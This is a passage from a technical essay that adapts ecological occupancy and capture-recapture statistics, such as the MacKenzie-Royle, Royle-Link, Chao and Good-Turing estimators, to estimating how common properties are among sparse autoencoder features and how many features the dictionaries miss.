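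The occupancy model has nothing to contribute if a property is a fixed fact about the weights. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features tied to a single token by comparing each decoder direction with the language model's vector for every token in its vocabulary. A feature qualified if its highest cosine was above 0.2 and if the relative gap between its two highest cosines was above the 99th percentile for its layer. This calculation uses no text, so repeating it will always give the same answer. Every feature would have the history 1111 or 0000, and the observed share would already be exact. (It also couldn't exceed 1 per cent, because of the percentile rule.)

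The same study's ablation results do depend on text. Cho and colleagues ablated 2,872 of these features in the LlamaScope family of dictionaries, using 4,096 text sequences. For 69.7 per cent of them, the average change in the score for the feature's token was larger than 0.1 in either direction. That figure comes from one body of text, which counts as a single visit, so we can't tell from it how many of the other features would pass on different text.

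Repeating a test also can't reveal a property that the test misses every time. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* found that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to that feature, probably because other features can carry the same information. If this redundancy hides the effect on every prompt, the feature will have the history 0000 after any number of batteries, and the occupancy model will tend to count it as lacking the property. That is correct if the property is "ablating this feature alone changes the output", but wrong if it is "the language model uses this feature", which requires a different test, such as steering.

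### A worked example with 400 features

A researcher draws 400 alive features at random and tests each one on four independent batteries. The tests produce 191 detections in total, and 104 of the features have at least one.

The naive prevalence is $104/400$, or 26 per cent. A single battery flagged only about 48 features on average, or 12 per cent.

The flagged features have an average of $191/104 = 1.84$ detections each. Dividing this by the four batteries gives 0.46, which overestimates the detection probability $d$ because it leaves out features that have the property but were missed by all four. The correct value satisfies $4d/d^* = 1.84$. The left side is 1.58 at $d = 0.3$, 1.84 at $d = 0.4$ and 2.13 at $d = 0.5$, so the detection probability is about 0.40.

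The chance that at least one of four batteries flags a feature with the property is then

$$d^* = 1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$$

and the estimated prevalence is $0.26/0.87$, or about 30 per cent. This amounts to about 120 of the 400 features, of which the batteries missed about 16.

The estimates depend only on the two totals, but the full counts let us check the fit. Here is one set of counts that matches the totals.

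| Times flagged | Features observed | Features expected from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 296.0 (15.6 with the property, 280.4 without) |
| 1 | 41 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 42 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.0 |

The model gives each of the 296 unflagged features the same chance of having the property, about 5 per cent, so it doesn't identify which 16 have it.

For a large sample, MacKenzie and Royle give the variance of the estimate as

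$$\text{Var}(\hat\psi) = \frac{\psi}{n}\left[(1-\psi) + \frac{1-d^*}{d^* - K d(1-d)^{K-1}}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from ordinary sampling error and the second from imperfect detection. In the example they are 0.70 and 0.25, which gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval of about 25 to 35 per cent. With perfect detection, the standard error would be 2.3 points.

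This formula can understate the error in small samples. MacKenzie and colleagues recommend a bootstrap instead. This means repeatedly drawing 400 features with replacement from the 400 tested, refitting the model each time and measuring how much the estimates vary.

### How many batteries to use

In the example, each of 400 features gets four batteries, for 1,600 tests in total. With the same prevalence and detection probability, dividing those tests differently between features and batteries would give a less precise estimate.

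| Batteries per feature | Features | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 800 | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 400 | 2.7 points |
| 8 | 200 | 3.3 points |

Running two batteries on each feature leaves the detection probability too uncertain, and running eight leaves too few features. MacKenzie and Royle tabulate the best number for many combinations of prevalence and detection probability. It is four for a prevalence of 30 per cent and a detection probability of 0.4, and rises to 16 if the detection probability is 0.1. With a detection probability of 0.4, it also rises with prevalence, from three batteries at 10 per cent to seven at 90 per cent. Only features with the property provide information about detection, so when the property is rare it is better to test more features with fewer batteries each.

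These numbers apply when every test takes the same effort. If the first battery for a feature takes ten times as much work as each later one, perhaps because the researcher must find passages that activate the feature, the best number of batteries per feature in the example rises from four to six.

A researcher could also stop testing each feature as soon as a battery flags it, which can save many tests when the property is common. If the prevalence is 70 per cent and the detection probability is 0.4, reaching a standard error of 4 percentage points takes 915 tests with a fixed number of batteries, but about 578 on average with early stopping. At a prevalence of 30 per cent, the two designs are almost equally efficient. Early stopping also gives less information about why detection varies, so it is a riskier choice for a first survey.

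Very low detection probabilities can make the occupancy estimate useless. MacKenzie and colleagues simulated surveys of 20 to 60 sites and found little bias with five or more visits if the detection probability was at least 0.3. With only two visits, the probability had to be at least 0.5. When detection was poor, some estimates approached 100 per cent, because an absent species was hard to distinguish from one that was present but missed on nearly every visit. They advise particular caution about estimates close to 100 per cent when the detection probability is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits.

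### Activation frequency as a covariate

Features that fire rarely are harder to test on random text. A feature that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has about a 39 per cent chance of firing in a battery of 50,000 tokens, while one that fires once in 1,000 tokens is almost certain to. Since ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, the detection probability depends on activation frequency.

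The occupancy model can include this as a covariate, which is a measured characteristic that helps to predict $d$, $\psi$ or both. If $x_i$ is the logarithm of feature $i$'s firing rate, the usual form is

$$\log\frac{d_i}{1-d_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{\psi_i}{1-\psi_i} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 x_i$$

The left-hand sides keep both probabilities between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses the four coefficients that maximise the likelihood, which is calculated with each feature's own $d_i$ and $\psi_i$. For a simple random sample, the estimated prevalence is the average of the $\psi_i$.

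For example, suppose that 200 rarely active features have a detection probability of 0.2, that 200 often-active ones have 0.6, and that 30 per cent of each group have the property. Four batteries would flag about 18 per cent of the rarely active features and 29 per cent of the others. Comparing these rates directly would make the property look much more common among often-active features. An occupancy model with a single detection probability would estimate an overall prevalence of about 25 per cent, which is too low. If $d$ were allowed to depend on how often a feature is active, the model would, apart from chance variation, estimate 30 per cent for both groups.

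A researcher can instead record a battery as missing when the feature never fired in it. Detection is then measured only in batteries where the feature was active, which removes one reason for detection to depend on how often the feature fires. But a feature that fires in none of the batteries drops out of the estimate, so the result describes only features that are active often enough to test.

Batteries of text chosen to suit each feature might further reduce the effect of frequency. The closest existing data come from Tian and colleagues, who measured feature sensitivity on generated texts. Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often a feature fires (−0.06), though the survey didn't include the rarest features. These data help estimate detection but not prevalence. They can't be used as an occupancy survey as they stand, because every feature was already known to activate on that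 kind of text, and a language model generated all ten texts for a feature in one request.

Frequency can also affect whether a feature has the property at all, as in the high-frequency band where Jedryszek and Crook found almost no clearly interpretable features. If a survey includes frequency only in the equation for $d$, a real difference in prevalence may look like a difference in detection. Including it in both equations lets the repeated tests separate the two. A lower $d$ reduces the number of detections per flagged feature, while a lower $\psi$ reduces the number of flagged features but not the number of detections for each.

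The data may not be enough to make this distinction. For spring peepers, MacKenzie and colleagues found that models in which detection depended on air temperature fitted far better than models with constant detection. For toads, all four combinations of temperature and habitat fitted about equally well, so they could not tell from the records which covariates mattered. The estimated share of wetlands with toads was still 0.49 or 0.50 in every model.

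## When the occupancy correction goes wrong

The worked example with 400 features met all the assumptions of the occupancy model. Real tests will not meet them exactly. Some violations hardly matter, but others make the corrected figure worse than the naive one.

### Some features are harder to detect than others

Suppose again that 30 per cent of 400 features have the property and that each feature gets four batteries. This time, half of the features with the property are easy to detect and half are hard. A battery has a 0.7 chance of flagging each easy feature and a 0.1 chance of flagging each hard one. Four batteries will flag 99 per cent of the easy half at least once but only 34 per cent of the hard half, so the naive prevalence is 20 per cent.

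Most of the flagged features come from the easy half, so they average 2.4 detections each. The simple occupancy model fits that average with a detection probability of 0.58, which implies that four batteries would miss only 3 per cent of features with the property. Its estimate is therefore about 21 per cent, barely more than the naive figure.

The error is much smaller when detection is only slightly uneven. In every row of this table, the true prevalence is 30 per cent and the average detection probability is 0.4.

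| Detection probability in each half | Naive prevalence | Occupancy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 26% | 30% |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 29% |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 23% | 25% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 20% | 21% |
| 0.8 and 0 | 15% | 15% |

*Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* (Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, 2014) derives the general pattern. Let $\bar d^*$ be the average chance that at least one battery flags a feature with the property, and let $\hat d^*$ be the occupancy model's estimate of that chance. In large samples, the naive prevalence approaches $\psi \bar d^*$ and the occupancy estimate approaches $\psi \bar d^*/\hat d^*$. Uneven detection makes $\hat d^*$ too high, so the occupancy estimate falls between the naive prevalence and the true one. It is as bad as the naive prevalence only if detection is all or nothing, as in the last row.

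Running more batteries brings the estimate closer to the true value. With detection probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the estimate rises to 24 per cent with eight batteries and 27 per cent with sixteen. Testing more features only narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

Features probably vary a lot in how easy their properties are to detect. A feature selective for a common first name could show its effect in nearly every battery, and one for a rare name in very few. Including activation frequency as a covariate accounts for part of this variation, but features that fire equally often can still differ. Ablating one of them may seldom change the output because other features compensate for its loss.

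The detection counts give some warning. In the example, about 22 features would have one detection, 19 would have two, 25 would have three and 14 would have four, while the fitted model predicts 14, 29, 27 and 9. With 400 features, a goodness-of-fit test would usually detect a mismatch this large. But the test can't reveal a group of features whose detection probability is close to zero, since they add almost nothing to these counts.

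### The Royle-Nichols model

Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, proposed a remedy for cases where detection varies because some sites have more animals than others. If site $i$ has $M_i$ animals and a visit detects each one independently with probability $c$, the visit misses them all with probability $(1-c)^{M_i}$. The detection probability for the site is therefore

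$$d_i = 1-(1-c)^{M_i}$$

Nobody observes $M_i$, so the model assumes it follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, as it would if animals were scattered at random. The share of occupied sites is then the chance that $M_i$ is at least 1, or $\psi = 1-e^{-\lambda}$. Like the simple model, this one has only two unknowns, $\lambda$ and $c$.

Royle and Nichols tried their model on five bird species at 50 points along a road survey route in New Hampshire, where the same observer visited each point 11 times. For the Hermit Thrush, the simple model gave an occupancy estimate of 0.417, while three versions of their model gave estimates between 0.479 and 0.492. For the other four species, the estimates from the two approaches differed by less than 0.05.

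For features, $M_i$ could be the number of kinds of context in which ablating the feature changes the output. A feature that matters in ten kinds of context is easier to detect than one that matters only in recipes. But the Poisson assumption is restrictive. When a property is fairly uncommon, the assumption implies that nearly all features with the property have an $M_i$ of exactly 1, so their chances of being detected can vary little. The Royle-Nichols model still returns about 21 per cent when fitted to the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1.

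Royle and Nichols got unstable results from a more flexible distribution, the negative binomial. It gave an estimated average of about 30 Wood Thrushes per point, which they considered impossible, and for most species the data put no upper limit on the average. They also warn that even the Poisson version may need several hundred sites.

Another option is to fit two classes of features, each with its own detection probability. Given the exact expected counts in the example, this would recover the true 30 per cent. But the model has four unknowns, and four batteries give only four independent counts, which leaves no data to check the fit. Running more batteries, or choosing passages that give every feature a fair chance to show its effect, is usually safer than using a more complex model.

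### False detections

Uneven detection makes the occupancy estimate too low, but never lower than the naive prevalence. False detections can cause a larger error by making the estimate too high. Suppose that 10 per cent of features have the property, each of four batteries flags them with probability 0.4, and each battery also flags 3 per cent of the features that lack it. The naive prevalence is then 19 per cent, nearly twice the true share, and the occupancy estimate is 30 per cent.

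The correction makes the error from false detections worse because a false detection usually happens only once per feature. When many features have a single detection, the test appears to miss the property most of the time it is present, so the occupancy model estimates a low detection probability and adds many supposedly missed cases.

*Optimising sampling and analysis protocols in environmental DNA studies* (Buxton, Matechou and colleagues, 2021) reports what looks like the same effect in a survey of great crested newts. Surveyors collected pond water, and a laboratory tested each sample 12 times for newt DNA. At least one test was positive at 28 per cent of ponds. A model that allows for false positives estimated occupancy at 0.26, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.14 to 0.41. A model that assumes no false positives estimated it at 0.47 (0.35 to 0.65).

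In the first model, the estimated false-positive rate was only about 2 per cent, both for collecting a sample and for each laboratory test. The second model could not treat isolated positive results as false positives, so its estimate of the chance that a test detects newt DNA in a sample was lower, at 0.55 compared with 0.84 in the first. Nobody knows the true occupancy of these ponds, and the first model depends partly on prior assumptions about the error rates. Buxton and colleagues prefer the first model's occupancy estimate, which is also closer to earlier estimates for the species.

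### Why false positives need extra information

The standard extension, which Royle and Link published in 2006, adds a false-alarm rate $a$, the chance that one visit records the species at a site where it is absent. The history 0110 can then arise in two ways:

$$\Pr(0110) = \psi\,(1-d)^2 d^2 + (1-\psi)\,(1-a)^2 a^2$$

Swapping $d$ with $a$ and $\psi$ with $1-\psi$ leaves this probability, and that of every other history, unchanged. A prevalence of 10 per cent with $d=0.4$ and $a=0.03$ therefore fits any dataset exactly as well as a prevalence of 90 per cent with $d=0.03$ and $a=0.4$. Requiring $d$ to be larger than $a$ rules out the second answer.

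The Royle-Link model still cannot distinguish false detections from true detections at sites where the species is hard to find, a harder problem that Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011) describe in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of features had the property, half of those were hard to detect, and there were no false alarms. The model fits the expected counts closely with a prevalence of about 16 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, because it treats most of the hard-to-detect half as false alarms.

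Repeating the same test more times may not resolve this, so researchers need some information about which detections are true. *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence* (Banner, Irvine and colleagues, 2018) lists three kinds of design that provide it.

Site confirmation adds a second method, used at some or all of the sites, that gives no false positives. Miller and colleagues combined surveys of frog calls, which listeners can misidentify, with visits to nearby ponds where observers could catch the frogs. For the pickerel frog, the estimated false-alarm rate was only 2.7 per cent per survey, but allowing for it cut the occupancy estimate by more than half. In a separate experiment with broadcast calls, where true occupancy was known, the simple model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80 per cent. Marking a small share of the true detections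 as certain made the estimates highly accurate. A researcher could apply this method to a model by running a much larger set of ablations on a random subset of features and counting only large, repeatable effects as certain.

*Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* (Goldman, Shinderman and colleagues, 2023) used certain and uncertain signs to estimate occupancy by the American pika, a small relative of the rabbit, in circular plots 24 metres across. The study treated sightings and some fresh droppings as certain, and calls as uncertain. On average, surveyors recorded a pika call in 4.3 per cent of surveys of plots that the model classed as unoccupied. Ignoring false detections of all kinds raised estimated occupancy by 9 per cent.

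Probably few of these calls were misidentified, since no other species there sounds much like a pika. Goldman and colleagues think most came from real pikas just outside the plot. Features can produce the same kind of error. If a passage activates two related features, a judge may correctly recognise a concept in the text but credit it to the wrong feature.

Calibration measures error rates on known cases, much as for the Rogan-Gladen correction, and the occupancy model then uses those rates. Both approaches share a weakness, since the known cases may differ from those in the survey. For example, Banner and colleagues note that reference recordings of bats are not always made in realistic conditions.

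Observation confirmation checks individual detections. Banner and colleagues studied it for bat surveys, in which software assigns a species to each recorded call and an expert can review the assignments. In simulations based on real surveys, estimates were still reasonable after they halved the expert checking. But on the nights chosen for review, the expert must check all the calls assigned to the species, or a representative sample, rather than stop at the first correct one. A researcher studying features could likewise choose some batteries at random and have a person review every passage that the judge counted as evidence for the property.

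These models don't always work even with such information. *Mislabeled and Misunderstood* (2026) reports that the false-positive models failed to converge for a survey of mammals in India. The researchers discarded the uncertain detections and fitted the standard model to the certain ones. This is a sensible fallback if enough certain detections remain. In simulations by Miller and colleagues, however, it did worse than keeping the uncertain detections and modelling their errors.

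### Using a classifier's confidence

The closest parallel to a survey with a language-model judge comes from automated bird recording. *A classification-occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* (Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 49 recorders placed in farmland in Saxony, Germany. A neural network called BirdNET identified the species in each three-second clip and gave a confidence score. Researchers usually discard detections whose score falls below a threshold, which removes some true detections and keeps some false ones.

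Ogawa and colleagues instead fed the scores into the occupancy model. They assumed that the (transformed) scores of true and false detections follow two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for true ones. Fitting the model requires no human labels. It estimates both curves together with occupancy, so it gives more weight to a high-scoring detection than to a low-scoring one.

In simulations, the fitting procedure converged in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. When it did, the 95 per cent intervals for occupancy contained the true value 84 to 94 per cent of the time in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, where false detections were rare and their scores overlapped little with those of true ones, this coverage was only 45 per cent. Coverage was below 5 per cent in every scenario for three simpler models, which ignored missed detections, false detections or both.

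The new model did less well on real birds. It fitted the recordings of all five species adequately, but predicted where human surveyors found the birds no better than the simpler models did. It did relatively poorly for the tree sparrow, probably because BirdNET confuses it with the similar-sounding house sparrow. The model assumes that a detection with a high score is likely to be true, which fails if the classifier gives high scores to false detections.

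A researcher could ask a language-model judge for a confidence score on each battery and use it in the same way. But the judge might well confuse similar properties, for example by confidently labelling features for fictional villains as features for deception. Ogawa and colleagues also warn against using the same classifier to build and evaluate a model, because errors common to both stages can make its predictions look better than they are. For features, the final check should come from ablations or human readers, not the same judge.

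### Tests that share blind spots

The newt survey also shows why repeated tests may provide less information than they seem to. In 13 per cent of surveys at ponds where somebody had seen newts, none of the 12 laboratory tests was positive. If each test independently had an 84 per cent chance of success, 12 failures would almost never happen. The water sample probably contained no newt DNA, in which case testing it more often would not help.

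For features, the passages are like the water sample and the judge's readings are like the laboratory tests. Suppose that 30 per cent of features have a property, that a set of passages has a 0.5 chance of including text that reveals it, and that the judge detects it 80 per cent of the time when it is there. With four readings per feature, the judge could read four separate sets once each. Each reading would then have a 0.4 chance of detecting the property in a feature that has it, and the occupancy model would correctly return 30 per cent. If the judge instead reads one set four times, only half of the features with the property can be detected. Those features average about 3.2 detections each, so the test looks very reliable and the model returns 15 per cent.

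In simulations by Buxton and colleagues, taking two water samples per pond instead of one narrowed the interval for occupancy by 21 to 66 per cent. They recommend two samples with four to six tests each over the current British commercial protocol of one sample and 12 tests. Similarly, a researcher with a fixed budget should draw new passages before adding readings of the old ones. With at least two sets of passages per feature and several readings of each set, a two-level occupancy model can separately estimate how often the passages fail and how often the judge fails.

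Batteries made of new passages can still miss the same features if all the passages come from one source. A language model asked to write test passages may never produce legal contracts or misspelled forum posts, however many batteries it writes, so a feature that matters only in such text would go undetected in all of them. Using several corpora and more than one generator makes this less likely and also allows a simple test of independence. If batteries from the same source give matching results more often than batteries from different sources, the same-source batteries are not independent.

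A shared judge can also repeat the same false alarm. A feature that wrongly passes all four batteries looks like the clearest possible case, and the Royle-Link model won't correct it because the model assumes false alarms are independent. A second judge helps most if it doesn't know what the first one decided, but consultation can also reduce errors. Strickfaden, Fagre and colleagues (2019), in *Dependent double-observer method reduces false-positive errors in auditory avian survey data*, had people identify recorded birdsong alone or in pairs who could consult each other. Among experts, 9.5 per cent of detections were wrong when they worked alone and 3.2 per cent when they worked in pairs. Among beginners, the figures were 49.1 and 39.1 per cent, so pairs of beginners still had a much higher error rate than experts working alone.

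### The dispute over whether to correct at all

Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, argue that these problems can make the correction pointless. They applied the occupancy model to birds in 55 patches of Australian woodland, each visited twice per survey. For one species, the yellow-rumped thornbill, the fitted occupancy swung between zero and one.

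Welsh and colleagues then simulated surveys in which occupancy was the same everywhere but detection depended on how many birds were present. The corrected estimates were about as biased as the uncorrected ones, and both showed occupancy rising with the age of the surrounding plantation, although there was no such trend. They conclude that researchers can't tell which estimate is better, because abundance can't be observed directly. They add that ignoring missed detections "can actually be better than trying to adjust" for them.

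Guillera-Arroita and colleagues reply that the simulation was an extreme case. More than a fifth of occupied sites had a detection probability below 0.05, and a similar share had one above 0.6. Even in this case, the corrected estimates had a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) 7 to 28 per cent lower than the uncorrected ones. The advantage was much larger when detection probability varied less.

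They concede that correction can do worse in small surveys. In one scenario with 55 sites, two visits and a true occupancy of 0.4, the corrected estimate had 2.8 times the mean squared error of the uncorrected one because it was much more variable. With 165 sites, the two had about the same error. But a researcher cannot tell from the uncorrected estimate alone whether the survey is one where skipping the correction is better. An uncorrected prevalence of 24 per cent could mean that 40 per cent of sites are occupied and the survey detects 60 per cent of them, or that 80 per cent are occupied and it detects 30 per cent.

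In a response, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse* (Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly, 2015), the critics describe their simulation as a counterexample to the belief that occupancy models work everywhere. They make the more modest claim, which is right, that missed detections are only one source of error and that correcting for one source while ignoring the rest can mislead. In the example with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, correcting only for missed detections raised the estimate from 19 to 30 per cent, when the true figure was 10.

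For features, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues' advice is the better default if the aim is to state a prevalence, the sample has several hundred features with four or more independent batteries each, and false alarms are very rare or the occupancy model accounts for them. The correction matters most when detection is poor, which is also when it is least stable. *Assessing the utility of statistical adjustments for imperfect detection* (2014) compared corrected and uncorrected figures for 84 tropical forest species and found that the gap between them widened as detection probability fell.

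With 50 features and two batteries, the uncorrected share is often more useful, if the researcher reports it as the share flagged rather than the share with the property. Uncorrected shares can also be enough for comparing two dictionaries. If the same batteries catch the same fraction of true cases in both and raise no false alarms, the ratio of the uncorrected shares equals the ratio of the true shares. Hutto (2016) makes a related case for uncorrected bird counts from surveys that use a fixed radius suited to the species. Comparisons between dictionaries or layers fail if detection differs between them. A property that is harder to detect in early layers will seem to become more common with depth, just as the simulated birds seemed to become more common with plantation age.

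Researchers can also keep testing the same feature for as long as their computing budget allows, which bird surveyors usually can't do with a site. In the example with detection probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, four batteries leave about 320 of the 400 features unflagged. Under the simple model, only about 3 of these have the property, but the true number is about 40. Suppose the researcher picks 100 of the unflagged features at random and gives each one 20 more batteries. If the simple model were right, about one of them would have the property. Instead, the extra batteries would detect it in about 11, which scales up to 35 among all 320 and raises the estimate from 21 to 29 per cent. Twenty extra batteries also create many more chances for a false alarm, so each new detection needs confirmation before it counts.

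## Features the dictionary missed or finds only sometimes

Extra batteries help only with features in the dictionary. Even a perfect survey of the dictionary leaves out any underlying features of the model that the SAE never learned. This omission can badly distort a claim about the model, though not one about the dictionary. Researchers can get some idea of what is missing by training the SAE several times, because different runs learn partly different features. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of unseen animals from repeated catches. No published work appears to apply their estimators to model features, and some of the estimators' assumptions fit features badly.

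### Which concepts get their own feature

Templeton and colleagues looked for missing features by giving Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that ended with a particular concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five features most active on the last token and had a language model describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. This procedure produced the figure of about 60 per cent for London boroughs. The model could name tens of streets in many of the boroughs.

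They also tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. The chance of having a feature followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of that frequency. The chance passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million alive features, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features.

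A dictionary therefore over-represents common concepts, so a property typical of rare concepts will look less common than it is. The bias can be extreme. In the synthetic test where most SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that the recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

But a dictionary that has no feature for something may still represent it with a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some of the boroughs without a feature may be represented this way, in which case it is unclear whether the dictionary has missed anything.

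### How far two training runs agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their features, and SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent.

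Gerasimov and colleagues found an average of about 75 per cent across 96 SAEs, but they used a looser rule, which applies the 0.7 cut-off to decoder directions alone and doesn't require one-to-one pairs. The two studies also used different models and dictionary sizes. Any of these differences could help explain the gap between 30 and 75 per cent, except the one-to-one requirement, which both studies found made almost no difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for its SAEs.

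Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 per cent. In a dictionary of their main type, about 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. The unstable share fell at first with longer training, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

### Estimating the total from two catches

Suppose a biologist catches $n_1$ fish in a lake, marks them and releases them. A later catch of $n_2$ fish includes $m$ with marks. If the lake holds $N$ fish and all are equally easy to catch, the later catch contains a share $n_2/N$ of the whole lake, so it should contain about the same share of the marked fish. Setting $m/n_1$ equal to $n_2/N$ gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

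$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For features, each training run is a catch and each match between runs is a marked fish. With 131,072 features in each run and 30 per cent shared, the estimate is $131{,}072/0.30$, or about 437,000 underlying features, of which each dictionary would contain about 30 per cent. The same calculation for Pythia-160M gives $32{,}768/0.42$, or about 78,000.

The estimate is too low if some features are easier to find than others in every run. For example, if 20,000 of 100,000 underlying features have a 90 per cent chance of appearing in any run and the other 80,000 have a 10 per cent chance, each run finds about 26,000 features, and two runs share about 17,000. The estimate is then about 40,000 instead of 100,000, because most of the features found in the first run are the easy ones, which the second run usually finds again.

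SAEs find some features much more consistently than others. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, paired the features of two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they fire. The average cosine similarity between paired features rose from 0.51 in the rarest group to 0.96 in the most frequent.

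### Chao's lower bound

With three or more runs, the counts contain information about features that are hard to find. Let $c_i$ be the chance that a run finds underlying feature $i$, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the numbers of features found in exactly one and exactly two of $K$ independent runs. We want $f_0$, the number found in none. On average,

$$f_0 = \sum_i (1-c_i)^K, \qquad f_1 = K\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)^{K-1}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}\sum_i c_i^2(1-c_i)^{K-2}$$

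The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that $(\sum a_i b_i)^2$ is never larger than $\sum a_i^2$ times $\sum b_i^2$. Taking $a_i^2$ from the sum for $f_0$ and $b_i^2$ from the sum for $f_2$ makes $a_i b_i$ the term in the sum for $f_1$. Rearranging gives

$$f_0 \ge \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

The right-hand side is Chao's estimator. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) describes it as perhaps the most used of its kind, and derives it for a slightly different sampling model, without the factor $(K-1)/K$. The estimator equals the true average only if every feature has the same chance of being found, and is otherwise too low. In the example with 100,000 features, four runs would find about 47,500 different features, and Chao's estimator would raise the total to about 90,000.

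For two runs of equal size, adding Chao's estimate to the number of features already found gives exactly the Lincoln-Petersen figure. The 437,000 is therefore a lower bound if features are distinct things and the runs are independent.

No estimator can give an upper bound on the total number of features without further assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that there may be many items whose probabilities are too small for any finite sample to reveal them. For example, a million features that each had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a run would add only about one feature per run. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability. A similar assumption for features would limit the total to those that the training method has a reasonable chance of finding.

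### What one more run would find

A less ambitious question has a more reliable answer. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?" The Good-Turing estimator addresses the latter by predicting how many new features one more run would find. A feature is new in that run if all $K$ earlier runs missed it, so the expected number is $\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)^K$. This is almost the same as the average of $f_1$ divided by $K$, so the estimate is simply

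$$\frac{f_1}{K}$$

*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) analyses this version, in which each observation can contain many features. The paper's "features" include genetic variants in a person's genome and species caught in a trap. It shows that as the number of observations grows, the estimator's typical error shrinks as fast as any estimator's can.

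Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The average number of such features per dictionary is $f_1/K$, so a tenth run should add about $0.35 \times 32{,}768$, or 11,500, features that none of the nine had found. The formula overstates the number, here by at most about 1,400.

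The two-run estimate can be much too low. In the same figures, two runs implied a total of 78,000 features, but nine runs each found 11,500 features that no other run found, which already makes more than 103,000.

Ayed and colleagues also assume that finding one feature doesn't affect the chance of finding another in the same run. This can't be quite right for an SAE, because its dictionary has a fixed number of places, so each feature it learns leaves less room for others. Their confidence interval depends on this assumption, though their prediction doesn't. To show how much can go wrong when the assumption fails, Eriksson imagines a region where all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. Similarly, if an SAE tends to learn certain features as a set, a few runs may produce no evidence that an alternative set exists.

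### Correcting a prevalence for instability

Features that are easy to find are overrepresented in every dictionary. If $y_i$ is 1 for underlying features that have the property and 0 for the rest, the share in a typical dictionary is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\, y_i}{\sum_i c_i} = \pi \times \frac{\text{average } c_i \text{ of features with the property}}{\text{average } c_i \text{ of all features}}$$

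This is a weighted prevalence, with weights the researcher didn't choose. The Horvitz-Thompson method can undo the weighting by counting each feature as one divided by its chance of being found. With several runs, that chance is easy to estimate. If a feature in one of 96 dictionaries recurs in $X$ of the other 95, a dictionary picked at random from the 96 contains it with probability $(X+1)/96$. The feature therefore counts $96/(X+1)$ times, which ranges from once if every run found it to 96 times if only one did.

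The weighted figures describe all the distinct features that at least one of the 96 runs found. They still leave out features that no run found.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results show how much this can change a prevalence. They compared automated descriptions of stable and unstable features, keeping only descriptions that predicted their feature's activations reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of 1,020 unstable features but only 11.3 per cent of those of 6,547 stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 32.0 per cent of those of stable ones. Combining the two groups gives the following shares.

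| How features count | "Substring" | "Phrase" |
|---|---|---|
| Stable features only | 11% | 32% |
| Every feature counts once | 15% | 28% |
| Weighted by one over the chance of being found | At least 32% | At most 11% |

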